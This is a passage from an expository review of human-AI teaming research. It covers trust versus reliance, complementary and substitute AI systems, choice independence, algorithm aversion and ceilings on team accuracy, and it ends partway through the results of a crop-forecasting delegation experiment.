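# Complementary and substitute AI systems in human-AI teams, and how an AI's errors in one task change reliance on it in another

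## Relying on one AI system for several tasks

Research on human-AI collaboration studies how people divide work with AI systems and how well they judge when to use a system's output. Most of it has looked at one system that helps with one task. But general-purpose assistants, such as chatbots built on large language models (programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text), help with many tasks, often in a single conversation. The same chatbot corrects prose, plans trips and answers factual questions, and its accuracy differs from task to task.

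Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a student who has an AI system fix the grammar of an essay and then trusts it to plan a trip to an unfamiliar city. Suppose the student writes well but knows nothing about the city, and the trip goes badly because the plan included a museum on a day it was closed and put two sights an hour apart in the same morning. The student has learned something about the system's travel planning, but it is much less clear that they have learned anything about its proofreading, and they may lose good help if they stop using it for essays. Alternatively, the system might "correct" a sentence that the student knows was right, and the student might then ignore its travel advice, which is the help they needed most. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people carried part of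 their opinion of a system from one task into the next.

### Trust, reliance and delegation

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and automated machinery, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. It defines trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Beliefs about a system shape trust in it, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

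Conversely, someone short of time may follow a system they have doubts about. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. Researchers do not all define trust in the same way. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, which Lee and See would count as an intention. On either definition, a questionnaire about trust cannot replace a record of what people did.

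People can rely on an AI in several ways. In advice-taking, the person looks at the AI's answer but makes the final decision, as when a writer asks for three possible rewrites and edits one of them. In delegation, the person hands the decision to the AI, as when a programmer accepts a suggested line of code without changing it.

Experiments on advice-taking use one of two layouts. In the sequential layout, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses, participants answer first, then see the AI's answer, then answer again. Researchers can then see whether the advice changed participants' answers and whether it improved them. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also needs the person's own prediction, because it compares actual results with the best result possible from combining the information in the human's and the AI's predictions. In the concurrent layout,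 the AI's answer appears together with the task. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer this layout, partly because many real workplaces never ask for an unaided human decision first, and partly because people may stick to an answer they have already given. Its drawback is that researchers don't know what the person would have decided alone.

In delegation experiments, whether participants see the AI's answer before deciding matters more for the student's problem. Biswas and colleagues had participants either accept the AI's output or act independently. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had participants hand over a forecast without seeing what the AI had predicted in that round. People who cannot see the answer cannot judge whether it looks right, so they decide based on what they expect of the system. A change in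 delegation is therefore fairly direct evidence that their expectations have changed.

### When reliance is appropriate

Schoeffer and colleagues set out the four possible cases for a single yes-or-no decision, given below with the common names for the two errors.

| | AI's answer is right | AI's answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person follows it** | Correct adherence; the decision is right | Over-reliance; the decision is wrong |
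| **Person overrides it** | Under-reliance; the decision is wrong | Correct overriding; the decision is right |

Both kinds of error have a long history outside AI. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. They also describe paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

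How often a person follows an AI is a poor measure of how well they choose when to follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example of ten decisions in which the AI is right on seven. Following every recommendation gives 70% accuracy, and overriding every one gives 30%. A person who follows exactly seven scores 100% if those are the seven correct ones, but only 40% if they include all three mistakes. Picking seven at random gives 58% on average, which is worse than following every recommendation.

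The same arithmetic makes real experiments harder to interpret. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) sorted trials into these four cases, with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Appropriate reliance, meaning the share of trials in either of the two correct cases, was 61.8% when participants saw only an overall recommendation and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of input, with explanations. The higher score doesn't show better judgement, because the second group was no better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad. The groups did differ in how often they followed the AI, and a participant who had followed it every time would have scored 75%.

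*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. This standard is demanding, and for some purposes it is the wrong one. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) points out that it judges a choice by an outcome the person could not know in advance. Suppose a forecasting model is right nine times in ten and its user six times in ten. Unless the user has a special reason to doubt a particular forecast, it is sensible to follow the model, yet the standard counts this as over-reliance whenever the model is wrong. The alternative is to judge the strategy, so that deferring to the AI is appropriate when it is expected to perform better than the person. In blind delegation, only the strategy can be judged, because the person never sees the AI's individual answers. Across several tasks, appropriate reliance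 then means relying on the AI for the tasks where it is expected to perform better and on oneself for the others.

### Complementary and substitute systems

When a person uses one AI system for two tasks, it matters how the AI's strengths compare with their own. Erlei and colleagues use "human expertise domain" for the task in which the person has a usable method and is fairly accurate. The "complementary expertise domain" is the task in which the person has little skill and could gain most from help. For the student, the first is grammar and the second is travel.

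A complementary system is accurate in the complementary expertise domain and makes errors in the human expertise domain. It plans good trips but makes grammar mistakes that the student could have avoided. A substitute system has the opposite pattern. It plans bad trips but handles the grammar well, which the student could largely have managed alone. These meanings differ from those in economics, where two goods are substitutes if a rise in the price of one increases demand for the other, and complements if it reduces that demand. The terms also don't refer here to whether AI replaces workers.

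Whether an AI system is a complement or a substitute depends on the user. Erlei and colleagues mention a diagnostic model that gives useful information about common illnesses such as flu but is less reliable for rarer ones such as epilepsy. For a general practitioner who recognises flu easily and seldom sees epilepsy, the model is a substitute. For a neurologist who recognises epilepsy easily and seldom sees flu, it is closer to a complement. Music services face a similar problem across many users, since some listeners know their favourite genres well but not podcasts, while others know podcasts well but not music.

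The AI often outperforms the person even in the human expertise domain. "Expertise" here compares the person's skill in one task with the same person's skill in another, so the AI may be ahead in both. In the forecasting experiment of Erlei and colleagues, people using a simple rule on the easier task still missed by about 8 units on average, compared with about 2.5 for the best available model. A substitute system can therefore be well worth using, and its user should delegate the familiar task to it if it is more accurate there, even if they feel little need to.

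### Choice independence

Dividing work in this way requires people to judge an AI system separately on each task. Lee and See call the attitude involved functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust reflects what each function of a machine can do rather than being the same for the whole machine. Choice independence is the corresponding condition on behaviour. If a person would delegate task A to a system that is good at both A and B, they should also delegate A to a system that is equally good at A but bad at B.

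Let $D_A$ be the share of task A decisions that people delegate, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the AI's accuracy in the two tasks. Choice independence then requires, for any two levels of accuracy $a_B$ and $a_B'$ in task B:

$$D_A(a_A, a_B) = D_A(a_A, a_B')$$

To test whether an AI's errors in one task change how much people rely on it in another, an experimenter can give two groups the same AI performance in task A, vary its performance between the groups only in task B, and compare how often each group delegates task A to it.

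The idea comes from the independence axiom in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Under this axiom, someone who prefers one gamble to another should keep that preference when the same third gamble is mixed into both. Erlei and colleagues adapt the axiom loosely. They treat the choice between one's own forecast and the AI's as a choice between two gambles, since neither is certain to be accurate, and they treat the other task as the third gamble, which should not change the preference. Decades of experiments have produced violations of the original axiom, though some have proved hard to replicate. Erlei and colleagues were the first to test the condition on delegation to AI, and they found violations.

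Choice independence requires only that performance in task B not affect a person's choices in task A. Whether they rely on the AI appropriately has to be judged separately. Someone who never delegates satisfies the condition but may still make poor decisions throughout. Violating it can also leave a person better off, if errors in task B happen to push them towards an AI that they were underusing in task A.

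It also works as a standard of good reasoning only if task B carries no information about task A, a restriction that Erlei and colleagues state explicitly. If the student's chatbot invented a museum, and the same tendency could lead it to make up a grammar rule, a careful person would treat the bad itinerary as some evidence about the essays. The student's experience with the tool also matters. After a hundred corrected essays, a bad itinerary should add very little to what the student knows about the chatbot's grammar, but on the first day it might reasonably add more. How much carry-over is justified in practice is disputed.

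### Algorithm aversion

Well before chatbots, researchers had found that people react strongly to a machine's mistakes within a single task. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants. In three, participants used application data to forecast how well business school students had done. In the other two, they forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. A statistical model forecast the same cases. In four of the studies, participants were randomly assigned to see the model's results, a human's results, both or neither; in the other, everyone saw both. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a human's would determine their bonus. The human forecasts were usually the participant's own, but in one study they were another person's.

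Human forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's on the student task and 90–97% more on the airline task. Yet people who had watched the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. People who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it outperform the human. Among only those who saw the model do better, the drop in choosing the model remains statistically significant in three of the four studies that allow the comparison, but not in the smaller airline study.

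In the first study, participants with no experience of either forecaster had more confidence in the model than in themselves (3.04 against 2.70 on a five-point scale), so they did not dislike machines in general. Among those who had watched the model, confidence in it was 2.49. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that varied whether participants saw them, while seeing a human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one. Dietvorst and colleagues compare this to a driver who forgives their own bad choice of route but stops using a GPS that makes the same mistake.

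In later work, however, Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people and found that reluctance to accept AI was small and shrinking. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), another meta-analysis, of 163 studies, found that people tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition wasn't met, they tended to prefer humans.

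How obvious a mistake is also affects reliance. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman) reports four experiments on errors that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. These errors put participants off more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, both for a predictive model and for a large language model. Participants avoided other people after blatant mistakes in much the same way, which casts some doubt on the idea that people treat machines uniquely harshly.

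In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the errors people saw and the forecasts they bet on belonged to the same task, so the errors were relevant to the choice. When a system does two tasks, its errors in one may not be relevant to whether people should rely on it in the other. Users may also notice its errors more in one task than in the other, because people are usually best at noticing mistakes in work they know well. A complementary system makes its mistakes in that work, where the user is more likely to catch them, while a substitute system makes them in work the user knows less well and may need someone else to check.

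## How different strengths can make a team better than its members

A person and an AI reach complementary team performance when they do better together than either does alone. The most they can gain from each other depends on how often both are wrong about the same case.

### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

Suppose a person and an AI each answer a yes-or-no question, and the person then picks one of the two answers. Someone who always picked the right answer when there was one to pick would be wrong only when both members were wrong:

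$$\text{highest possible team accuracy} = 1 - P(\text{person wrong and AI wrong})$$

If a person is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of cases. The ceiling on the team's accuracy is then 97%. Errors usually overlap more than that, because a blurred scan or an ambiguous sentence is hard for anyone. If both are wrong on 12% of cases, the ceiling falls to 88%, only three points above the AI alone. Those three points are the cases that the AI gets wrong and the person gets right.

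A less accurate AI can therefore be the better partner. The table compares this 85% accurate AI, whose errors overlap heavily with the person's, with a 75% accurate AI whose errors are independent of the person's.

| Share of cases | With the 85% AI | With the 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 77% | 60% |
| Only the person right | 3% | 20% |
| Only the AI right | 8% | 15% |
| Both wrong | 12% | 5% |
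| **Ceiling** | **88%** | **95%** |

A person can reach a higher maximum score with the weaker AI, but it disagrees with them on 35% of cases, compared with 11% for the stronger AI, which gives them more chances to pick the wrong answer. Someone who settles 80% of disagreements correctly scores about 86% with the stronger AI and 88% with the weaker one. Someone who settles only half correctly scores 82.5% with the stronger AI and 77.5% with the weaker one. The two AIs lead to equal scores when the person settles about 71% of disagreements correctly, and a person below that rate would do best to accept the stronger AI's answer every time.

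Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give a general condition for success. Assume that the person never departs from an answer that both members gave. Then only overrides can separate the team's accuracy from the AI's:

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = P(\text{overrides a wrong AI}) - P(\text{overrides a right AI})$$

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the team outperforms both if and only if the person's overrides fix more errors than they cause.

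Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven sets of clinical data, in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. In three of the seven, the team did better than either the clinicians or the AI alone. In one of these, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips of lesions in the bowel. The endoscopists alone were right 77% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 80%. The endoscopist's first diagnosis and the AI's answer were both wrong in 13% of cases, so a team that always chose the right answer when either had it would have reached 87%. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 94%.

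A team that could outperform its members may still fail to do so. In a study of knee scans with 12 radiologists and a simulated AI, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong on only 5% of cases, so always choosing the correct answer when either gave it would have produced 95% accuracy. The radiologists scored 76% alone and 77% with the AI, while the AI scored 80% alone.

In all four studies where the team fell short, the AI was the stronger member. Across these studies, Campagner and colleagues counted 1,339 cases where clinicians stuck to a wrong answer when the AI was right, and only 169 where they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. This suggests that the teams fell short because clinicians overrode the AI too readily. Campagner and colleagues instead suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. Having clinicians commit to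 an answer before they saw the AI's may have contributed to the overriding.

### Different information and different capability

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, trace differences between human and AI errors to two sources, information and capability. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while a model may have only the scan. Even with the same information, a person and a model may process it differently. A model can detect tiny variations in an image, while a person can draw on general knowledge of how the world works. The researchers ran one experiment on each source.

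In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses with help from a model that used the address, the number of rooms and the floor area. About half of them also saw a photograph of each house, which the model never had. People working alone were off by about $251,000 on average without the photograph and $201,000 with it, both worse than the model's $163,000. When people with photographs adjusted the model's estimates, the error fell to $148,000, significantly better than the model alone. Without photographs it was $160,000, which was not significantly better. People who were clearly worse at the task could still improve on the model because they had relevant information that it lacked.

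In the second experiment, 144 people classified 15 distorted pictures with help from one of two models. One was an ordinary image classifier. The researchers had trained the other, the complementary model, to do well on pictures that people find hard. People alone were right about 70% of the time, and each model was right on 73% of the pictures. The person and the model were both wrong on 20% of cases with the ordinary model and 2% with the complementary one. Team accuracy was 75% with the ordinary model and 85% with the complementary one.

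The higher ceiling explains only part of this difference. Participants also achieved a larger share of the possible gain, 89% with the complementary model compared with 58% with the ordinary one. This is probably because the complementary model made its mistakes on pictures that people found easy, where wrong answers are easy to notice.

The experiment doesn't show that replacing an ordinary model with a complementary one would bring a gain of this size. On the full set of test pictures, the complementary model was right 66% of the time and the ordinary one 73%. Hemmer and colleagues selected 15 pictures on which the two were equally accurate, taking into account where their errors differed. This isolates the effect of different errors, but someone choosing between the models would also have to consider the complementary model's lower overall accuracy.

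The ceiling applies only when the team has to pick one of its members' answers. Hemmer and colleagues also allow for answers that neither member had at first. For example, a radiologist might suspect a malignant tumour while an AI finds no cancer, and after comparing their reasons they might conclude that the tumour is benign. In the two experiments, such improvements appeared for only three of the 15 houses and three of the 15 pictures.

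### Dividing work within a task and between tasks

Hemmer and colleagues credit Rastogi and colleagues with distinguishing two kinds of complementarity. In within-instance complementarity, the person and the AI both contribute to the same decision, as they did with the house prices. In across-instance complementarity, the person makes some of the decisions and the AI makes the others. When one system serves in several tasks, the simplest way to divide the decisions is to give each whole task to whichever member is better at it.

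Suppose a person makes equal numbers of decisions in a familiar task and an unfamiliar one, and can choose between a complementary and a substitute system with the same average accuracy.

| | Familiar task | Unfamiliar task | Average alone | Average when each task goes to the better member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 90% | 50% | 70% | – |
| Complementary system | 70% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Substitute system | 90% | 70% | 80% | 80% |

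With the complementary system, the person does the familiar task, delegates the other and reaches 90%. With the substitute, the person gains ten points over working unaided, but no division of the two tasks does better than the AI alone.

Dividing work by task takes less skill than picking answers case by case, because the person only needs to know who is better at each task and doesn't have to spot individual mistakes. But the team misses the cases in which the weaker member would have been right. The division also depends heavily on the person's beliefs about the AI. If a user of the complementary system sees it fail at the familiar task and concludes that it is poor at everything, they will take back the unfamiliar task, and their accuracy will fall from 90% to 70%.

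### Experiments on overlapping strengths

In *You Complete Me*, Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022) tested whether people can recognise a partner whose strengths differ from their own. Participants guessed an object's category from its shape, saw an AI assistant's guess and then made a final choice. After each round they learned whether they and the AI had been right. The assistant's expertise ranged from completely overlapping with the participant's to perfectly complementing it. Participants could tell where the assistant was an expert, and the more its expertise complemented their own, the more they relied on it and the better they did.

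Participants' stated trust did not always rise with their reliance. In a second study, Zhang and colleagues added written explanations to the assistant's guesses. People agreed with the AI more often when the explanation used "embracing" language, which endorsed the guess, and less often when it used "distancing" language. Such wording can improve decisions only if it reflects how likely the AI is to be right. If the assistant endorsed every guess, people would agree with it more often, including when it was wrong.

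In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy constant and changed only the kind of error it made. They recruited 58 players of Stall Catchers, an online game in which volunteers help Alzheimer's research by judging whether blood is flowing or stalled in a vessel of a mouse's brain. Players watched 40 videos without help, practised with a simulated AI on another 40, and then judged a final 40 with its recommendations. The AI was always right 75% of the time, and players were randomly assigned to one of three versions:

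- The balanced version was right on 75% of stalled vessels and 75% of flowing ones.
- The stall-detecting version was right on 95% of stalled vessels but only 55% of flowing ones.
- The flow-detecting version was right on 55% of stalled vessels and 95% of flowing ones.

Without help, players recognised about 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The stall-detecting version therefore complemented them, because it was good at recognising stalled vessels and made its mistakes on flowing ones, which players could judge for themselves.

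Across all players, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, with no significant difference between the versions. The versions did differ among the 33 players of medium skill. The eight who used the stall-detecting version improved from 70% to 80%, and six of them finished above the AI's 75%. With each of the other versions, players improved by about four points on average, which was not statistically significant. The 16 weakest players improved from 51% to 67%, still below the AI, and the nine strongest scored 88% both with and without it. The main result comes from only eight people, so it needs a larger test.

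Players benefited from the complementary AI even though most didn't recognize its pattern of errors. When asked which kind of error the AI made more often, 62% said it made both equally, whichever version they had used. Yet players accepted a wrong recommendation on only 8% of videos with the stall-detecting version, compared with 13% with the flow-detecting one. As with the pictures in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI made mistakes that people were well placed to catch.

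In an earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) showed what happens when errors overlap. They noticed that research on AI explanations had mostly used AI systems far more accurate than their users. In one such experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI scored 87% by itself. Bansal and colleagues instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 participants for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

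Teams of a person and an AI scored higher than either did alone in all three tasks. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%. In relative terms, teams scored 20% higher than unaided people on logic questions but only 2% higher on book reviews. The AI's errors overlapped most with people's on book reviews, so it was little help with the reviews people found hard. Among the participants whose comments the researchers analysed, 30% of those who judged book reviews had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who answered logic questions. The tasks also differed in other ways, including the number of possible answers, so overlapping errors may not fully explain the difference in gains.

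Explanations brought no significant further improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. More recent work suggests that good confidence scores are more useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were all 66% accurate but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more likely participants were to do better with the AI than either they or the AI did alone. Reliable confidence scores help people settle disagreements with the AI, though they don't raise the highest accuracy the team could reach.

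### How often teams beat their better member

Single experiments show that complementary team performance is possible, but finding out whether it is usual requires a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, update their 2024 meta-analysis. The earlier one covered 370 results from 106 experiments, most of them with traditional predictive models, and the new one covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, all with generative AI. Both express differences in standard deviations, where 0.5 is conventionally a medium-sized effect.

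| Team compared with | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, then, AI helps people, but people working with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. The two collections of studies hardly overlap, so the newer finding is close to an independent replication. It rests on much less evidence than the total of 1,955 results suggests, because only 171 of them came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. Removing outliers shrinks the shortfall to −0.20.

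The results behind these averages vary considerably. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) breaks down the 2024 result by whether the person or the AI was stronger. The team beat its better member by 0.46 when that member was the person, but fell short by 0.54 when it was the AI. People seem to be better at using a weaker adviser selectively than at deferring to a stronger one, which is consistent with the clinicians' tendency to keep wrong answers.

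In the 2026 data, teams also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The arithmetic of dividing tasks predicts this result, but the data support it only weakly. Not all the experimenters randomly assigned whether people divided the work, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. They treat the finding as a hypothesis to test in controlled experiments.

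*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports another success. Participants managed stock with the help of a conventional optimisation algorithm, and some also saw recommendations from a large language model that had used the same algorithm. Averaged over three scenarios, those who saw the recommendations scored 0.534, about 10% more than the better of the two alternatives, a person without the language model or the language model without a person.

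The choice of comparison matters just as much in very large studies. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but the difference was not statistically significant.

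This is strong evidence that AI support improves on screening without AI, but it doesn't yet show complementary team performance because the comparison leaves out the AI working alone. With as few false alarms, the radiologists improved on the software if it would have found 78% of the cancers by itself, but made the results worse if it would have found 83%. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls an improvement on the unaided person "human augmentation" and reserves "synergy" for a team that beats both members. A hospital that will keep its radiologists in any case may only need to know about augmentation, but synergy matters when it is deciding whether they should review every scan.

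### Less room as models improve

A person can improve on an AI only in cases that the AI gets wrong, so the gain can't exceed the AI's error rate. An AI that is right 85% of the time can be improved on by at most 15 percentage points, and one that is right 98% of the time by at most two. The smaller gain is also harder to achieve. Suppose again that the person is right 80% of the time and that errors are independent. The person then has to settle more than 59% of disagreements correctly to beat the 85% AI, but more than 92% to beat the 98% AI, because the 98% AI is right in nearly all of them.

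As models surpass people in more tasks, more teams face the second situation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that in decision tasks where the AI is already stronger, adding a person has repeatedly made results worse unless someone carefully designed the collaboration. The *AutoAnalysis* project shows how the division of work has shifted. AI agents searched for studies, screened 15,495 records, read the papers and extracted the numbers, while the three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

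A person's advantage over a model in information can outlast an advantage in skill, because even a better model can't use information it never receives. But the advantage can disappear if the model gets the same information. In the house-price experiment, people helped because the model had no access to the photographs, and many current models can interpret photographs. Similarly, a doctor who learns something by talking with a patient has an advantage only until someone passes it on to the model.

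Human-AI teams may have more room to outperform their members in creative work. In the generative AI experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI clearly outperformed people at making decisions, but was about as good as they were at creating content such as text or images. These results may understate what current models can do, because the meta-analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear well after the models they test.

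Models are also still better at some tasks than others, so dividing tasks between people and an AI can improve a team's accuracy even when having people check the AI's individual answers no longer does. But if the AI is better than people at every task, dividing the tasks won't make the team more accurate.

### Is complementarity the right measure?

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers ask too much of complementary team performance when they treat it as the goal of collaboration. They make four criticisms:

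- It lacks a theory. The distinction between information and capability says where differences come from, but not how a person and an AI should combine their answers.
- It is available only afterwards. Measuring it requires the correct answers, so it can't tell a doctor whether to follow the AI on the patient in front of them.
- It concerns only relative accuracy. Two poor decision-makers can pass by being slightly less poor together, and a team can pass on average while doing worse for some groups of people.
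- It ignores the size and cost of the gain. A tiny improvement that takes an hour of checking counts the same as a large one that takes a second.

The third criticism also applies in reverse. If an AI makes no errors, no team can outperform it, so a person who sensibly defers to it every time still fails the test.

Ferrario and colleagues base their repair on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. They treat the person, the AI and the rules for combining their answers as one such process. A patient or judge deciding whether to accept the output can then take a record of complementary performance as evidence that the process is reliable. Other evidence includes tests under realistic conditions, training for users and monitoring after updates. They propose a checklist for reporting this evidence, and advise regulators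 against making complementarity a legal requirement.

To deal with cost, they subtract it from the gain. Let $\Delta$ be the reduction in error compared with the better member, $c$ the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ the reduction in error that an institution demands for each unit of cost:

$$\text{net gain} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

If a clinic requires half a percentage point of extra accuracy for every minute added to a case, a two-point improvement justifies up to four extra minutes. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory where an examiner's judgements nearly always match those of a voice-recognition tool. Combining the two improves accuracy slightly, but the examiner must document each extra step well enough to defend it in court, which delays other cases, so the laboratory may reasonably give up the small gain.

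The proposal addresses the fourth criticism well, although someone still has to choose $\lambda$, and that choice can determine the result. It only partly addresses the second, because a good record is a reason to trust the process in general, but the doctor still has to decide whether this patient is an exception. A good record on one task also does not establish that the same person and AI would do well together on another.

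## The crop-forecasting experiment on complementary and substitute models

Dividing tasks between a person and an AI system works only if the person judges the system separately on each task. Erlei and colleagues tested whether people do this in a preregistered online experiment where 611 participants forecast how much water two crops would need. Participants could delegate either forecast to an AI model. The model's accuracy on each crop varied by group.

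### One easy crop and one hard crop

Participants played a farmer growing a hectare each of two invented crops, Meemmaseed and Vussanut. In each round they saw three numbers: hours of sunshine per day (between 1 and 18), average temperature in degrees Fahrenheit (32 to 108) and wind speed in kilometres per hour (5 to 61). From these they had to forecast how much water each crop needed, in thousands of gallons. Writing $S$, $T$ and $W$ for sunshine, temperature and wind, the true amounts were:

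$$\text{Meemmaseed} = 40 + 0.1S + 0T + 0.9W + e$$

$$\text{Vussanut} = 40 + 0.15S + 0.55T - 0.3W + e$$

The last term, $e$, is a random error that nobody could predict. With 10 hours of sunshine, a temperature of 70 degrees and a wind speed of 30, Meemmaseed needs 68 units of water and Vussanut needs 71, not counting the random error.

Meemmaseed was the easy crop, so it served as the human expertise domain. Nearly all the variation in its needs came from the wind. The instructions described the crop as "unaffected by different temperatures, but very sensitive to wind speed" and advised participants to concentrate on the wind and ignore the temperature. A participant who added 40 to the wind speed would have been off by only two or three units, apart from the random error.

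Vussanut, the hard crop, was the complementary expertise domain. Participants got no hint for it and had to discover that temperature mattered most and that wind reduced this crop's need for water, although it increased the other crop's.

The hint gave people some skill without making them experts. Their forecasts were off by an average of 8 or 9 units for the easy crop and 12 to 14 for the hard one. They were also more confident about the easy crop. For that crop, 40% had "a fair amount" or "a lot" of confidence in their own forecasts, compared with 13% for the hard crop. The share with no confidence at all was 5% for the easy crop and 25% for the hard one.

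### What participants saw and decided

At the start, participants knew only that the model used the same three numbers as they did. They then studied 20 past rounds. For each crop, a table listed the three numbers, the water the crop had needed, the model's forecast and the size of its error. A graph showed the model's errors on both crops.

Participants then completed 10 unpaid training rounds. In each round, they forecast both crops, then saw their own forecasts, the model's forecasts and the correct answers. They could reopen the table and the graph at any time.

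In the 10 paid rounds, participants again forecast both crops, but no longer received feedback. They then decided separately for each crop whether to submit their own forecast or delegate to the model, without seeing the model's forecast. A perfect forecast earned 35 coins, each unit of error cost one coin, and 14 coins were worth £1. One paid round, drawn at random, determined the bonus, so participants had a reason to take every round seriously.

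Everyone made a forecast before deciding whether to delegate, so the researchers know how accurate people would have been in the rounds they delegated. Participants also saw 30 rounds of the model's forecasts for each crop before the paid rounds began. On the crop where the model was meant to be equally accurate for the groups being compared, its average error in training differed between them by less than 0.1 units. Any difference in delegation is therefore hard to attribute to differences in the model's training accuracy on that crop.

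### Six versions of the experiment

Erlei and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of six conditions, which combined three models with two kinds of random error.

The best-possible model used the correct formula for both crops, so it missed only because of the random error. Nobody could expect to beat it in the long run, so its users should have delegated every forecast to it. The substitute model used the correct formula for the easy crop but made extra errors on the hard one. The complementary model did the reverse.

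The random error, or noise, affected both the crops' needs and how well anyone could forecast them. Under steady noise, each round had a random error of up to 5 units in either direction. Under rare noise, 80% of rounds had no random error, and the rest had one of up to 27 units in either direction. The average size of the error was almost the same, about 2.5 units under steady noise and 2.7 under rare noise.

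The researchers changed the pattern of the model's errors along with the noise. Under steady noise, an erring model made the best possible forecast half the time and otherwise added an error of 24 units on the easy crop or 30 on the hard one. Under rare noise, it always added a moderate error, of 10 to 14 units on the easy crop or 13 to 17 on the hard one. The added error averaged 12 units on the easy crop and 15 on the hard one under both kinds of noise.

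The table gives the average errors in the paid rounds.

| Noise | Model | Participants | Easy crop: person | Easy crop: model | Hard crop: person | Hard crop: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Best-possible | 102 | 7.8 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 2.5 |
| Steady | Substitute | 103 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 12.8 | 16.6 |
| Steady | Complementary | 100 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Rare | Best-possible | 101 | 9.1 | 2.5 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
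| Rare | Substitute | 100 | 9.3 | 3.1 | 13.9 | 17.8 |
| Rare | Complementary | 105 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 13.6 | 2.5 |

An erring model was worse than the average person on the crop where it erred and much better on the other, so a typical user of either model would do best to delegate only the crop the model forecast well. Under steady noise, a person of average skill who did this with the complementary model would have an average error of 5.7 units across the two crops, compared with 8.2 for the model alone and 10.8 for the person alone. With the substitute model, the best division would give an average error of 7.7, compared with 9.5 for the model alone and 10.5 for the person alone. Error is lower with the complementary model, but working with either model can be more accurate than the model or the person alone if people delegate the right crop.

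### Errors on the hard crop reduced delegation of the easy one

If choice independence holds, people should delegate a crop equally often to two models that forecast it equally well. The next table shows the actual delegation rates.

| Crop delegated | Noise | Model good at both crops | Model errs on the other crop | Difference | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Steady | 46% | 35% | −11 points | 0.034 |
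| Easy | Rare | 52% | 41% | −11 points | 0.038 |
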